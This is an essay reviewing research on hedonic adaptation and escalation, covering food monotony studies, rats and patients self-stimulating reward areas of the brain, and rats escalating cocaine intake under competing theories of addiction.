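Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, tested whether liking keeps falling over weeks or months, which a lunch experiment can't show. They studied 48 refugees from Ethiopia in a settlement in eastern Sudan. Half had lived there for about six months, mainly on millet, beans and milk made from powder. The others had arrived two days earlier. Everyone tasted a mouthful each of three regular foods and three comparable foods from a local market: a wheat bread, a lentil stew and a wheat-germ milk.

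The newcomers liked both sets equally, rating the regular foods 1.31 and the market foods 1.29 on a scale from −2 to +2. The long-term residents gave the market foods 1.31 but the regular foods only 0.28. The residents enjoyed the market foods as much as the newcomers did, so low spirits after six months in a camp can't explain their lower rating of the regular foods. Rolls and de Waal did not follow the same people over time, but the two groups were similar in age, language and health. Their study is some of the best evidence that liking for a constant stimulus can fall almost to neutral. To escape the monotony, the refugees also traded rations with local people for smaller amounts of different, less nutritious food.

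A larger menu slows the decline but doesn't always prevent it. Rolls and de Waal cite earlier studies in which people ate from about 15 foods over 18 days, or about 41 foods over 37 days, and came to like some of the foods less. Tinned meats did worst, and Barbara Rolls reports that people still disliked them three to six months after one of the studies ended, although they had not liked them much to begin with. Bread, dairy products, coffee, sweets and desserts kept their appeal. Bread-like staples lost theirs in the refugee settlement, perhaps because the residents had so little else to eat and ate them for so much longer.

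Choosing the food also helps. In a study that Barbara Rolls cites, people were as satisfied with a three-day menu they had planned themselves as with a six-day menu someone else had planned.

Barbara Rolls found no sign that rats tired of variety itself over seven weeks. Rats that had crackers, biscuits and chocolate alongside their ordinary chow ate more than rats with chow and only one of these foods. The difference lasted for the whole experiment, and the rats with more variety put on weight. Four familiar foods were apparently enough to sustain the effect, although the experiment measured how much the rats ate, not how much they liked the food.

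Cutting variety to make people eat less has not clearly worked. *Savoring Satiety*, a study of the brain's response to repeated foods, describes trials of restricted diets as inconclusive about long-term weight loss. Body weight depends on much more than how much people like their food, so these trials are weak evidence about whether monotony makes food less enjoyable.

### How quickly old favourites recover

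People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no loss of interest, according to a study that Redden cites, so a week was apparently long enough for them to recover fully. In *Variety Amnesia*, Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) studied people who had consumed something until they no longer enjoyed it. In one result that Redden describes, people who heard the chorus of their favourite song twenty times had hardly recovered three weeks later. Unlike the macaroni eaters, who stopped after each meal, these listeners had to continue well past the point of boredom. Their slow recovery fits the prediction that continuing after a response has reached its lowest point delays its return, though people may also recover from food and music at different rates.

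Memory affects recovery too. Galak and colleagues found that people recovered faster when they recalled the variety of other things they had consumed, but they rarely recalled it unprompted. In three experiments, *Interference of the End* found that people decided how soon to eat a food again based mainly on how much they had enjoyed the last mouthfuls. Someone who stops while a dessert still tastes good will probably want it again sooner than someone who eats all of it.

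Thinking about the same food differently can slow how quickly enjoyment fades. In *Reducing Satiation* (2008), people's enjoyment of jelly beans declined more slowly when labels identified each one by flavour, such as cherry or orange, than when every label said "jelly bean". Everyone ate the same assortment, so this kind of novelty doesn't require a new sweet.

A drawback of variety, as Redden points out, is that a person who is bored with their favourite restaurant has to go to one they like less. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) tested when switching is worthwhile. They asked 106 people to choose their three favourite songs from a list of 21, then played them either the top choice nine times or a mixture of all three. People enjoyed the mixture more when the songs played without gaps, but enjoyed the repeated favourite more when there was a minute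 between songs. The short rest had removed the need for novelty, so the mixture only added songs they liked less.

### Repetition that people enjoy

Liking sometimes rises with repetition. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. It mostly applies to things that are unfamiliar at first. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell that Redden cites, people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less by the end, but came to like it more. A maximiser who drops each new food after one try could miss this rise.

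People also underestimate how much they will enjoy familiar things. O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, participants visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once in full. Some then predicted how they would react to doing it again, and others did it again. The repeat was less dull than people predicted. *You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, an article in *The Citizen*, reports that people enjoyed the second time as much as the first. According to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, O'Brien's explanation is that people who imagine repeating an experience replay the same version in their heads. A real second visit to an exhibition can reveal things they missed.

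A second viewing is very different from a twentieth, however, and films and exhibitions contain more to discover than a plate of millet. O'Brien himself told *The Citizen* that something new is often still the better choice. People do not always overestimate how bored they will get. In research Redden cites, buyers underestimated how much they would tire of a product once they owned it. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* found that enjoyment fell steadily for some people, abruptly for others, and not at all for still others.

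### Rotating familiar pleasures or finding new ones

Novelty can prevent escalation only if old pleasures recover before they are repeated. Suppose a dish loses six points of liking each time someone eats it and regains one point a day. A person who eats one dish every evening can keep liking steady indefinitely by rotating six dishes, because each has six days to recover. With only three dishes, each regains three of the six points it lost, and liking falls with every round. If recovery slows to half a point a day, the person needs twelve dishes. If part of each loss is permanent, no fixed menu is large enough, so the person has to keep finding dishes they have never eaten.

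Rotating the same six dishes is not escalation, since neither the strength of the food nor the rate of new dishes rises. Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary eating is like this. Liking for macaroni served weekly recovered fully, and bread and coffee kept their appeal on menus of 15 to 41 foods. A rest is usually enough to restore liking for a familiar dish, so the premise that only a stronger or newer stimulus can do so is usually false for food. The refugees had only three regular foods, which were too few to rotate. Even a successful rotation can lead to larger meals if the variety comes within one meal instead of from day to day.

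The search for new things becomes escalation when pleasures wear out faster than they recover. People can cause this by overusing a favourite, as with the chorus played twenty times. If they started with what they liked most, each replacement is likely to be a little worse, not better or stronger as escalation is usually pictured. Galak told Scientific American, in *Mixing memory with reality* (2009), that people who stop enjoying things have to find "the next best thing", and that if this never ends they will never be happy with what they have.

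## Rats and patients with electrodes in reward areas

People tire of a food partly because of its taste and partly because they are full. A current applied to the brain bypasses the tongue and stomach, so it might give a pleasure that never fades. Rats will work to receive such a current, as Olds and Milner found in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Psychologists call this behaviour intracranial self-stimulation. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (2024), Olds came across the effect by chance when one of his rats kept going back to the place where he had stimulated it.

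### Thousands of presses an hour

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) describes screwing a small plastic holder to a rat's skull, with two fine silver wires running down into the brain, and putting the rat in a box with a pedal. Each press sent a current through the wires for up to half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening they could look out of, and five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding current raised the rate to at least 200 presses an hour.

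The rate depended on where the wires ended. It reached 7,000 an hour in part of the midbrain and often 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, but only 400 to 1,100 at the front of the hypothalamus and about 200 at the front of the forebrain. Olds placed 76 electrodes to get a rough sample of the midbrain and forebrain. Stimulation made rats seek more at 36 of these sites, made them avoid it at 11, and had no effect on motivation at the rest.

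Olds also had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal, because pressing it in a cramped box might be no more than a compulsive tic. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, even though they had received no current since the day before. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for the current than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did for food.

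When brief, intense bursts of current to the lateral hypothalamus are available all the time, rats will keep working for them and give up their only chance that day to eat. Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* cites two studies that found this, including Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*.

### Why recent consumption makes no difference

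Rats want less sugar water after drinking a lot of it, but they usually want more current after a thousand bursts. To find out why, Shizgal and his colleague Kent Conover tested whether the current imitates a taste. If it did, anything that changed a rat's appetite for the taste should also change the appeal of the current. When they used a diuretic to deplete rats of sodium, salt water became much more attractive, but the current did not. When they let large amounts of sugar solution collect in rats' guts, the solution lost much of its appeal and sometimes became unpleasant, while the current lost little or none of its value.

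Shizgal concludes that the electrode stimulates the pathway after the point where the body's needs adjust the value of each taste. In his account, the brain works out separately what a thing is, when it will be available and how much it is worth. The current supplies a signal of worth without identifying the valuable thing, so no feeling of fullness can apply to it. The signal seems to be a count of nerve impulses in a fixed time. A hundred neurons firing ten times each are worth the same to the rat as twenty firing fifty times each.

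Hunger affects how much rats press at some electrode sites. One of Olds's rats pressed three times as much when hungry, but only at one low current, and the difference disappeared when he raised the current.

Shizgal describes how the current's value to a rat climbs steeply as the current gets stronger and then levels off. The value also levels off as a train of pulses gets longer, and it does so faster for strong trains than for weak ones. Once a train is long enough, a rat is indifferent between it and a longer one of the same strength. People likewise tend to judge an experience by its peak and its end and neglect how long it lasted.

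This levelling off differs from adaptation, which would make the value fall as the train goes on, not just stop rising. But it limits escalation, since a stronger or longer train adds nothing beyond the plateau. Olds found an extreme case in the septal area, a part of the forebrain, where rats reached their full pressing rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150. He reasoned that only a thin layer of cells near those electrodes was rewarding, so the extra current reached only neutral tissue. In the middle of the hypothalamus, pressing dipped at some higher currents, apparently because the current had spread to cells with a punishing effect.

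None of this shows how the value changes during a single long train of stimulation. Rats readily press a lever to start one and, if the experimenters have chosen the site and current carefully, don't press a second lever to stop it. If someone interrupts the train, the rats rush to restart it. Shizgal proposed a more sensitive test, which to his knowledge nobody had tried. At different moments in the train, the experimenter would offer the rat another reward for giving up the rest. If the current was losing its value, the rat would accept smaller and smaller rewards as the train went on.

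### Three meanings of "no tolerance"

Writers who favour engineering happiness have taken self-stimulation as proof that pleasure need not fade. HedWeb's *Hypermotivation* says that self-stimulation "never ceases to feel sublime", however often the subject presses. The suggested reason is that drugs such as cocaine cause the brain's stress system to counteract their effects, while a current acts at a later stage, on the final pathway for pleasure. HedWeb acknowledges that the absence of tolerance is controversial. The claim also conflates three questions: whether animals press less during a long session, whether they need more current after months of use, and whether the current continues to feel good.

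Whether rats slowed down during long sessions depended on where the electrode was. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One that pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. This slowing is satiation, and rest seems to reverse it, since rats with an hour a day usually kept up their rates for as long as Olds tested them.

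The evidence on months of use is encouraging for HedWeb but thin. Olds's rats pressed steadily for months, but most of these tests used 60 to 100 microamperes. Rats typically start to work for the current at 20 or 30, a level known as the self-stimulation threshold. If a rat's threshold had risen from 20 to 30, it might well have pressed just as hard at 80. Olds ran a better test on one rat with a septal electrode, taking it through the whole range of currents every day for eight months. Each time, the rat pressed at its full rate from 10 microamperes upwards. But Olds raised the current in steps of 10, so he could have missed a small shift. Thresholds can rise, as they do in rats that take a lot of cocaine.

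Nobody can ask a rat whether the current still feels good. Steady pressing would settle the matter only if pressing measured pleasure.

### Light instead of current

An electrode excites every kind of nerve fibre near its tip, so it is hard to know which cells matter. In newer experiments, researchers make the dopamine neurons of mice sensitive to light and run an optical fibre to them. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice pressing for light did not slow down the way mice pressing for food do once they have had enough. When the researchers required more presses for each burst, the mice pressed faster. They could evidently have pressed faster before, so they may have been aiming for a certain rate of stimulation rather than the highest they could get. Shizgal reports that rats with electrodes,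 by contrast, work less for the current when it takes more presses.

Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, also found that mice adjusted their pressing to the amount of light each press delivered. The researchers then fixed that amount and let 43 mice earn up to 80 stimulations a day. Over 12 days the mice took less and less time to reach the limit, eventually less than an hour. This is escalation in frequency, but mice still learning what a lever does will speed up anyway, and the daily limit hid any increase in the total they wanted.

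Some of the mice later behaved like addicts. Thirty days after their last session, mice in the same box pressed vigorously to turn on a lamp that had once signalled the stimulation, even though no stimulation followed. In a separate test, every third stimulation came with a foot shock strong enough to stop mice pressing for sugar altogether. Some mice cut their presses by more than 80 per cent, while others pressed almost as much as before. When Pascoli and colleagues repeated the test with cocaine, five mice persisted and seventeen gave up.

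Before the shocks began, the mice that later persisted and those that gave up worked about equally hard for the light. The persistent mice had become more impatient, however, making more useless presses in the few seconds between earning the light and getting it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, also found no difference in motivation. In their persistent mice, a midbrain region involved in defence responded less to the shock, and damping that region in other mice made them persist too. Pascoli (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, traced persistence to stronger connections between the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the dorsal striatum, deeper down. Strengthening these connections in mice that had given up made them press compulsively.

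Compulsion can therefore develop without an increase in the strength of the stimulus, which the mice could not change. Not every animal that works for stimulation is addicted. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, found that mice quickly reduced their pressing once it stopped producing light. Shizgal describes a rat that lies down and yawns when the barrier opens, having learned within a few trials that the current at the end of the runway is off.

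### Heath's patients and the woman with the dial

Unlike rats, people can say what the stimulation feels like. The American psychiatrist Robert Heath let two patients stimulate their own brains and recorded what they told him. He concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, which counting their presses alone would not have shown. Patients have described stimulation in other regions, similar to those that rats work for, as pleasant. In 1972 Heath used electrodes to try to make a 24-year-old gay man, who had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression, have sex with a woman. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* calls this one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of "gay conversion therapy".

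*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986, quoted at length on Mind Hacks) describes the most detailed human case of compulsive self-stimulation, that of a 48-year-old woman. Surgeons had put an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current with a dial. She soon noticed that the stimulation was also erotic. She most liked to run the current continuously at 75 per cent of the maximum and add short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her but never brought her to orgasm.

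At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected to wash or to look after her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She carried on despite several episodes of a racing heart, and the left side of her body became weak and numb during stimulation. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but soon demanded the device back. In the last two years before the report, her compulsive use came with frequent attacks of anxiety and almost complete inactivity.

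Portenoy and his colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The case is much weaker evidence about why people escalate the stimulation. Bursts at full strength increased the patient's pleasure, so she had a reason to turn up the dial even if 75 per cent still felt as good as before. She may also have become used to the stimulation, or begun to want it more without enjoying it more. Monthly ratings of her pleasure at a fixed setting could have distinguished between these explanations.

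Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 report on a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered that turning his implant on and off gave him a feeling like morphine. He kept switching it instead of leaving it on, so part of the pleasure may have come from the change in current. If so, a short pause would have had the same effect as a higher setting.

### Asking for a little more

In deep brain stimulation today, a battery under the skin sends pulses to electrodes in the brain, and a doctor usually sets the voltage. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or depression. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts the case of a German man of 33 with OCD and severe anxiety, whose electrodes ended in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik, who published the case with two colleagues in 2012,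 had tried different voltages while the man rated his feelings out of ten:

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on three volts, at which he felt more or less normal. The next day he said he felt fine, but asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that people need room for their mood to go up and down so that good events can still feel good. The man gave in, but eventually stopped coming for check-ups.

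His request is not clear evidence of adaptation, because three volts apparently felt no worse after a day. He had just experienced four volts, and normal may have seemed dull by comparison, as breakfast perhaps did to the Illinois lottery winners. His ratings also peaked at about four volts, much as ratings of sweetness peak on the Wundt curve. If the peak stayed there, a man who controlled his own voltage would stop at about that level. It is unknown whether a month at four volts would have moved the peak.

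Helen Mayberg, an American neurologist who treats depression by stimulating a different region, told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system would produce "people who demand more and more current". Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn who does stimulate it, replied that he had never seen even mild mania in patients with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of reward fibres. He said the worst effect of too much current was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. His reply is reassuring about mania but doesn't fully answer Mayberg's concern that patients would ask for more. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a patient with OCD who was very happy with her stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms.

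### The smile that fades

Euphoria from direct brain stimulation often fades while the stimulation continues, which suggests that the effect is subject to adaptation. According to *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, a study of patients with OCD, mood lifts temporarily within minutes or hours, whereas obsessions and compulsions improve over days or weeks. During surgery, stimulation in or near the nucleus accumbens makes some patients smile or laugh. *Long-term habituation of the smile response with deep brain stimulation* (2006) reports that this response habituated in one patient who was followed for a year. In a larger group, doctors saw the smiles and laughter less often one and two months after the operation and not at all in later tests.

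A smile is only an outward sign of pleasure and might fade for other reasons, such as changes in the tissue around the electrode. But these observations are the closest we have to repeated measurements of liking under direct stimulation, and they support premise 1 of the escalation argument, that liking for a constant stimulus falls. They are also some evidence against the idea that a current bypasses the brain's tendency to adjust.

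Patients with tremor give another reason to doubt that idea, although their treatment has nothing to do with pleasure. *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes* describes cases in which the supplier of the stimulation, the doctor, keeps raising the settings. Each increase helps for a time, and then the tremor gets worse again. In one study, careful tuning of the stimulation reduced the tremor, but most of that improvement had gone ten weeks later.

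The antidepressant effect of stimulation can last longer than the initial lift in mood. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that about half of the patients in two small studies of nucleus accumbens stimulation were still responding after 10 to 12 months. An earlier study found no significant improvement on individual questions about the ability to feel pleasure. Patients may become much less depressed without feeling continuous enjoyment, and Mayberg says the same of her patients. They felt a sudden lightness in the operating theatre, but their lasting recovery was gradual and unrelated to euphoria.

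### Pleasure or only wanting?

The early researchers called the rewarding sites pleasure areas. But in the forum post *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain uses research on liking and wanting to argue that someone who paid a surgeon for such an electrode would badly want to keep the current on without being happy.

Two findings in rats favour this view, besides the dopamine experiments that first separated wanting from liking. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat whose electrode made it eat also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, it should have made the rats eat less. An electrode that creates wanting would explain both the eating and the self-stimulation. Rats also want the current more when they have just received some. Shizgal cites experiments in which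 thirsty rats preferred the current to water if they had just had a free sample of the current, but chose water if they had not. Yvain similarly reports having no desire for a tin of Pringles until eating the first crisp.

However, patients have described intense pleasure, including the woman who reported arousal and the young man who rated his pleasure ten out of ten. But their electrodes were in different places, and their reports can't show what a rat with a hypothalamic electrode feels.

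Shizgal takes a middle position. He thinks the current produces a signal to continue, which can steer behaviour without being felt. In a study he cites, heroin addicts worked hard for doses of morphine that they rated at zero for both liking and monetary value, but they rated higher doses positively. Shizgal therefore expects the signal to be felt as pleasure only when it is strong. He adds that even a strong signal may go unfelt if it is predictable and the response is well practised. A rat that has pressed a million times is highly practised, so on this account its pleasure might have faded long ago even if its pressing never slowed.

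If the hypothalamic rats felt pleasure as steadily as they pressed, premise 1 would be false for them. An animal maximising pleasure would not need a stronger current or anything new. It would never leave the pedal, and the harm would come from neglecting other things, such as food. But if the rats only wanted the current, an animal maximising liking might not press at all, and the rats' persistence is no evidence that pleasure can last. We would then lose the best apparent exception to hedonic adaptation.

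Pleasure is better documented in patients than in rats, but whether stronger stimulation brings back a faded feeling (premise 3) is still an open question. Raising the voltage made Synofzik's patient happier within minutes, but he had not been at the lower settings long enough to tire of them. Researchers could test the premise by waiting until a patient's smile had gone, turning up the current, and seeing whether the smile returned and how long it lasted.

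## Rats with short and long access to cocaine

Researchers can watch escalation from the first dose in rats that inject themselves with a drug. Serge Ahmed and George Koob, neuroscientists at the Scripps Research Institute in California, studied rats that took cocaine this way. They and two colleagues later also measured self-stimulation thresholds, since a rat that starts to need a stronger current probably has a less responsive reward system.

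### One hour a day or six

Rats that can get cocaine for three hours a day or less usually take about the same amount every day. In 1998 Ahmed and Koob gave 12 rats cocaine for one hour a day and another 12 for six hours. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) reports that the one-hour rats' intake stayed low and steady. The six-hour rats were taking significantly more by the fifth session, and their intake kept rising. They also took more in the first hour of each session, so the extra time alone did not explain the increase. When the researchers changed the dose per injection, both groups adjusted their pressing to compensate, but the six-hour rats took almost twice as much cocaine at every dose.

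These rats escalated by injecting more often, because the experimenters fixed the dose per injection. In a later experiment that Ahmed (2012) describes in *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals*, rats with long access could choose the dose and gradually chose larger ones. Ahmed estimates that about 70 per cent of rats with long access to cocaine escalate, compared with about 12 per cent of those with short access. Rats also escalate their use of heroin and methamphetamine, but not of nicotine, probably because they find nicotine unpleasant. However, Koob and colleagues describe rats that could take heroin for 23 hours a day, whose intake peaked by the fifth week and then levelled off. The model with partial adaptation would predict this, though side effects could also limit intake.

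In 2002 Ahmed, Paul Kenny, Koob and Athina Markou ran the cocaine experiment again with electrodes in the rats' hypothalamus. After some one-hour sessions, they formed two groups with the same average weight, cocaine intake and threshold. One group continued with an hour a day and the other moved to six hours. A third group never had cocaine. The researchers measured every rat's threshold 3 hours and again 17 to 22 hours after each session.

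Only the six-hour rats escalated, from an average of 75.5 injections a day to 125 over 12 days. Their thresholds rose to 30 per cent above baseline, while those of the other two groups did not rise. The thresholds began to climb before the cocaine intake did, and the rats whose thresholds climbed fastest also escalated fastest, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two slopes, where 1 would be a perfect match. The six-hour rats responded to the current as quickly as the others, so they were not simply too sluggish to press. Their thresholds stayed high for at least eight days.

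Cocaine temporarily lowers the threshold, and a test dose after the escalation lowered it by as much as before, but from a higher baseline. Suppose a rat's threshold starts at 100 and a dose of cocaine lowers it by 25, to 75. After the escalation the threshold starts at 130, and the same dose lowers it only to 105. The rat's reward system is then less responsive with cocaine than it used to be without any. Getting back to 75 would take a drop of 55, more than twice what the old dose provides. Koob and colleagues conclude that tolerance does not readily explain the result. In terms of Frederick and Loewenstein's prisoner example, it looks more like a shifted baseline than desensitisation.

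Another experiment suggests why an hour of access a day did not raise thresholds. The researchers let 11 rats take a set number of injections and then measured their thresholds over the next two days. After 10 or 20 injections, thresholds were lower at 15 minutes and back to normal within two hours. After 40, they were lower at 15 minutes but higher than normal at 2 and 24 hours. After 80, they tended to be higher even at 15 minutes and were still raised at 48 hours. The six-hour rats began with about 75 injections a day, or 13 an hour. At that rate, a one-hour rat would take few enough injections for its thresholds to return to normal within two hours, but a six-hour rat would start each session with its thresholds still somewhat raised from the day before.

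For small amounts of cocaine, then, a pause is enough to restore the reward system, contrary to premise 4 of the escalation argument. Ahmed reports that rats with short access kept their intake stable for months. With large amounts, a stronger stimulus helps only briefly, if at all, and lowers the starting point for next time. Rats that had escalated also recovered slowly. In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), Ahmed and Koob cut rats back from six hours of access a day to one. Two months later, the rats were still taking more than before they escalated.

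In the threshold experiment, the deficit appeared before the escalation, which suggests that it drove the escalation. But heavy use also raises thresholds, so each may have increased the other. It is also uncertain whether the rats felt less pleasure, because a rat that needs a stronger current before it will press may want the current less without liking it any less.

### How an opponent process works

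The idea that the brain counteracts its own pleasures is older than these experiments. Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, describe a couple whose pleasure in each other's touch declines slightly after a few moments. They write that the couple would normally respond by increasing the stimulation, which is a simple example of escalation. Instead, the telephone rings and one partner leaves to answer it. The other becomes tense and irritable and craves more, but after a while turns on the television and is back to normal.

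Solomon and Corbit explain this pattern with two processes. A pleasant stimulus triggers an a-process, which produces the pleasure and lasts only as long as the stimulus. The a-process triggers a b-process, which produces the opposite feeling and is slow to start, build up and fade. The person feels the a-process minus the b-process.

Suppose a drug's a-process has a strength of 10 while the drug is active. The user feels a rush of 10, which settles to 6 as the b-process grows to 4. When the drug wears off, the a-process stops at once but the b-process lingers, so the feeling drops to −4 and then gradually returns to zero.

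Repetition strengthens the b-process and leaves the a-process almost unchanged. After many doses, the b-process might start almost immediately and grow to 9. The user then feels only 1 from the drug and −9 when it wears off, and takes longer to recover. Solomon and Corbit point out that if the low were simple contrast, it should shrink as the pleasure shrinks. They describe experienced opiate users who no longer get a rush and feel only normal on the drug, but suffer far worse without it than they did at first.

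The theory applies to unpleasant experiences too. Novice parachutists are terrified during the jump and stunned after landing, while experienced ones are tense during the jump and elated afterwards, sometimes for hours. Someone with no other source of pleasure might therefore seek out something frightening for the feeling that follows.

If Solomon and Corbit are right, liking for a constant stimulus falls, and after enough repetition it may fall to neutral or below. But disuse weakens the b-process, so a long enough pause should restore the original pleasure. Getting through the pause is difficult for an opiate user, because the b-process may take months to subside and another dose would end the misery at once. By contrast, a dog that has eaten one M&M stares at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then loses interest. Its craving passes so quickly that it never needs another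 sweet to relieve it, and Solomon and Corbit think no lasting addiction can develop in such cases.

### A baseline that keeps sinking

In the original theory, the user eventually returns to the same neutral point. Koob and the French neuroscientist Michel Le Moal proposed that an addicted user does not get back to that point. If the next dose comes before the b-process has faded, the user starts below it and sinks a little further each time, like the six-hour rats.

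They call this allostasis, in contrast to homeostasis, in which a system returns to a fixed set point, as a thermostat returns a room to 20 degrees. *Drug addiction, dysregulation of reward, and allostasis* (2001) defines it as keeping the reward system apparently stable by changing the mechanisms behind it. The cost is a lasting shift in the set point. (This set point is the resting level of the reward system, not the level of happiness to which people are said to return after a wedding or a lottery win.)

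Koob and Le Moal (2008), in *Addiction and the Brain Antireward System*, distinguish two ways this happens. The reward system can weaken, for example through a loss of dopamine function, and heavy use can also activate a separate stress system that adds distress. They cite some evidence of both in rats. In these studies, 12 hours of continuous cocaine use lowered dopamine and serotonin in the nucleus accumbens, and corticotropin-releasing factor, a stress chemical, rose sharply in part of the amygdala during withdrawal.

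On this account, people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to relieve a bad feeling it has caused. They may take more and more without ever getting back the pleasure they began with.

### Wanting that grows by itself

Robinson and Berridge developed their theory of incentive sensitisation in 1993 because relief from withdrawal left too much of addiction unexplained. They point out that people become addicted to cocaine although its withdrawal symptoms are fairly weak, and that many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as the sight of a syringe. This change can last for years. People therefore want the drug in bursts, when something reminds them of it, whether or not they feel bad or still enjoy the drug.

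This theory can explain a rising dose without any loss of pleasure. Users may take more because they want it more. They may also have become tolerant to the drug's unpleasant or disabling effects, which had kept them from taking more.

The theories make these different predictions:

| | Opponent process and allostasis | Incentive sensitisation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the drug | Falls | Falls or stays the same |
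| Feeling between doses | Gets worse | Need not change |
| Main motive for continuing | Relief | Wanting triggered by cues |
| Weeks after stopping | Urge weakens if the deficit heals | Urge persists or grows |
| Riskiest pattern of use | Heavy use with little time to recover | Repeated bursts with pauses |

The rising thresholds support allostasis on the second prediction, but the best evidence on liking in people supports Robinson and Berridge. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers, in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Some people with Parkinson's disease crave their dopamine medication and visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions, although they do not necessarily like it more than other patients. Robinson and Berridge accept that some users lose pleasure in their drug,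 but see little evidence that this is usual.

Experiments on dopamine at first seemed to count against sensitisation. Ahmed, Lin and colleagues (2003), in *Escalation of cocaine self-administration*, concluded that rats can escalate their intake without any change in how much cocaine raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, a defence of the allostatic view, adds that cocaine's growing effect on rats' movements, the classic sign of sensitisation, occurs independently of escalation. Robinson and Berridge reply that tolerance and withdrawal hide sensitisation for days or weeks after heavy use. Other researchers found sensitisation of both movement and dopamine when they waited 30 days after long access to cocaine ended.

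Timing also matters for the fourth prediction. Craving for a drug is often stronger after a month without it than in the first few days, when withdrawal is at its worst. This is hard to explain with a theory based on relief, but Koob and Le Moal expect the set point to remain shifted long after drug use stops. Thresholds measured over eight days can't show whether the deficit lasts long enough to explain relapse months later.

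Some evidence conflicts with the proposed stress mechanism. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, stimulating corticotropin-releasing factor in the amygdala or nucleus accumbens made rats pursue rewards more eagerly. The rats did not avoid this stimulation and if anything sought it out, so the chemical does not always cause distress. Robinson and Berridge also mention reports that happy events such as a promotion or a lottery win can lead to relapse.

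The two theories are partly compatible. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress, and suggest that withdrawal may increase wanting. The sinking baseline is the better-supported explanation of why rats increase their cocaine intake over 12 days of heavy use. Sensitisation better explains why people who have recovered from withdrawal, and expect little pleasure, start using drugs again.

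Researchers still disagree about whether sensitisation applies to opioids. Critics point to two brain-scanning studies in which heroin or a similar drug released no measurable dopamine in people who had used heroin for about ten years. Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that these people were on methadone and were scanned 24 hours after the last dose, when tolerance would hide sensitisation. In another study, morphine changed the dopamine signal by 8 to 9 per cent in people who had used opioids but were not dependent. Because the scans are so insensitive, this change may correspond to nearly a fivefold increase in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge concede that human studies are few and have conflicting results.

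### Cocaine in bursts

The fifth prediction, about patterns of use, is the easiest to test in rats. Robinson and Berridge argue that six hours of continuous access poorly imitates human cocaine use, which usually comes in binges with pauses between them. With intermittent access, rats can take as much as they like for a short time and then have to wait, so brain cocaine levels repeatedly spike and fall.

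*Incentive and dopamine sensitization produced by intermittent but not long access cocaine* compared intermittent and long access directly. Rats with intermittent access took much less cocaine in total but developed more addiction-like behaviour. Their motivation for cocaine increased more, and cues associated with the drug were more likely to make them seek it again. The total amount of cocaine a rat took therefore did not determine how motivated it became.

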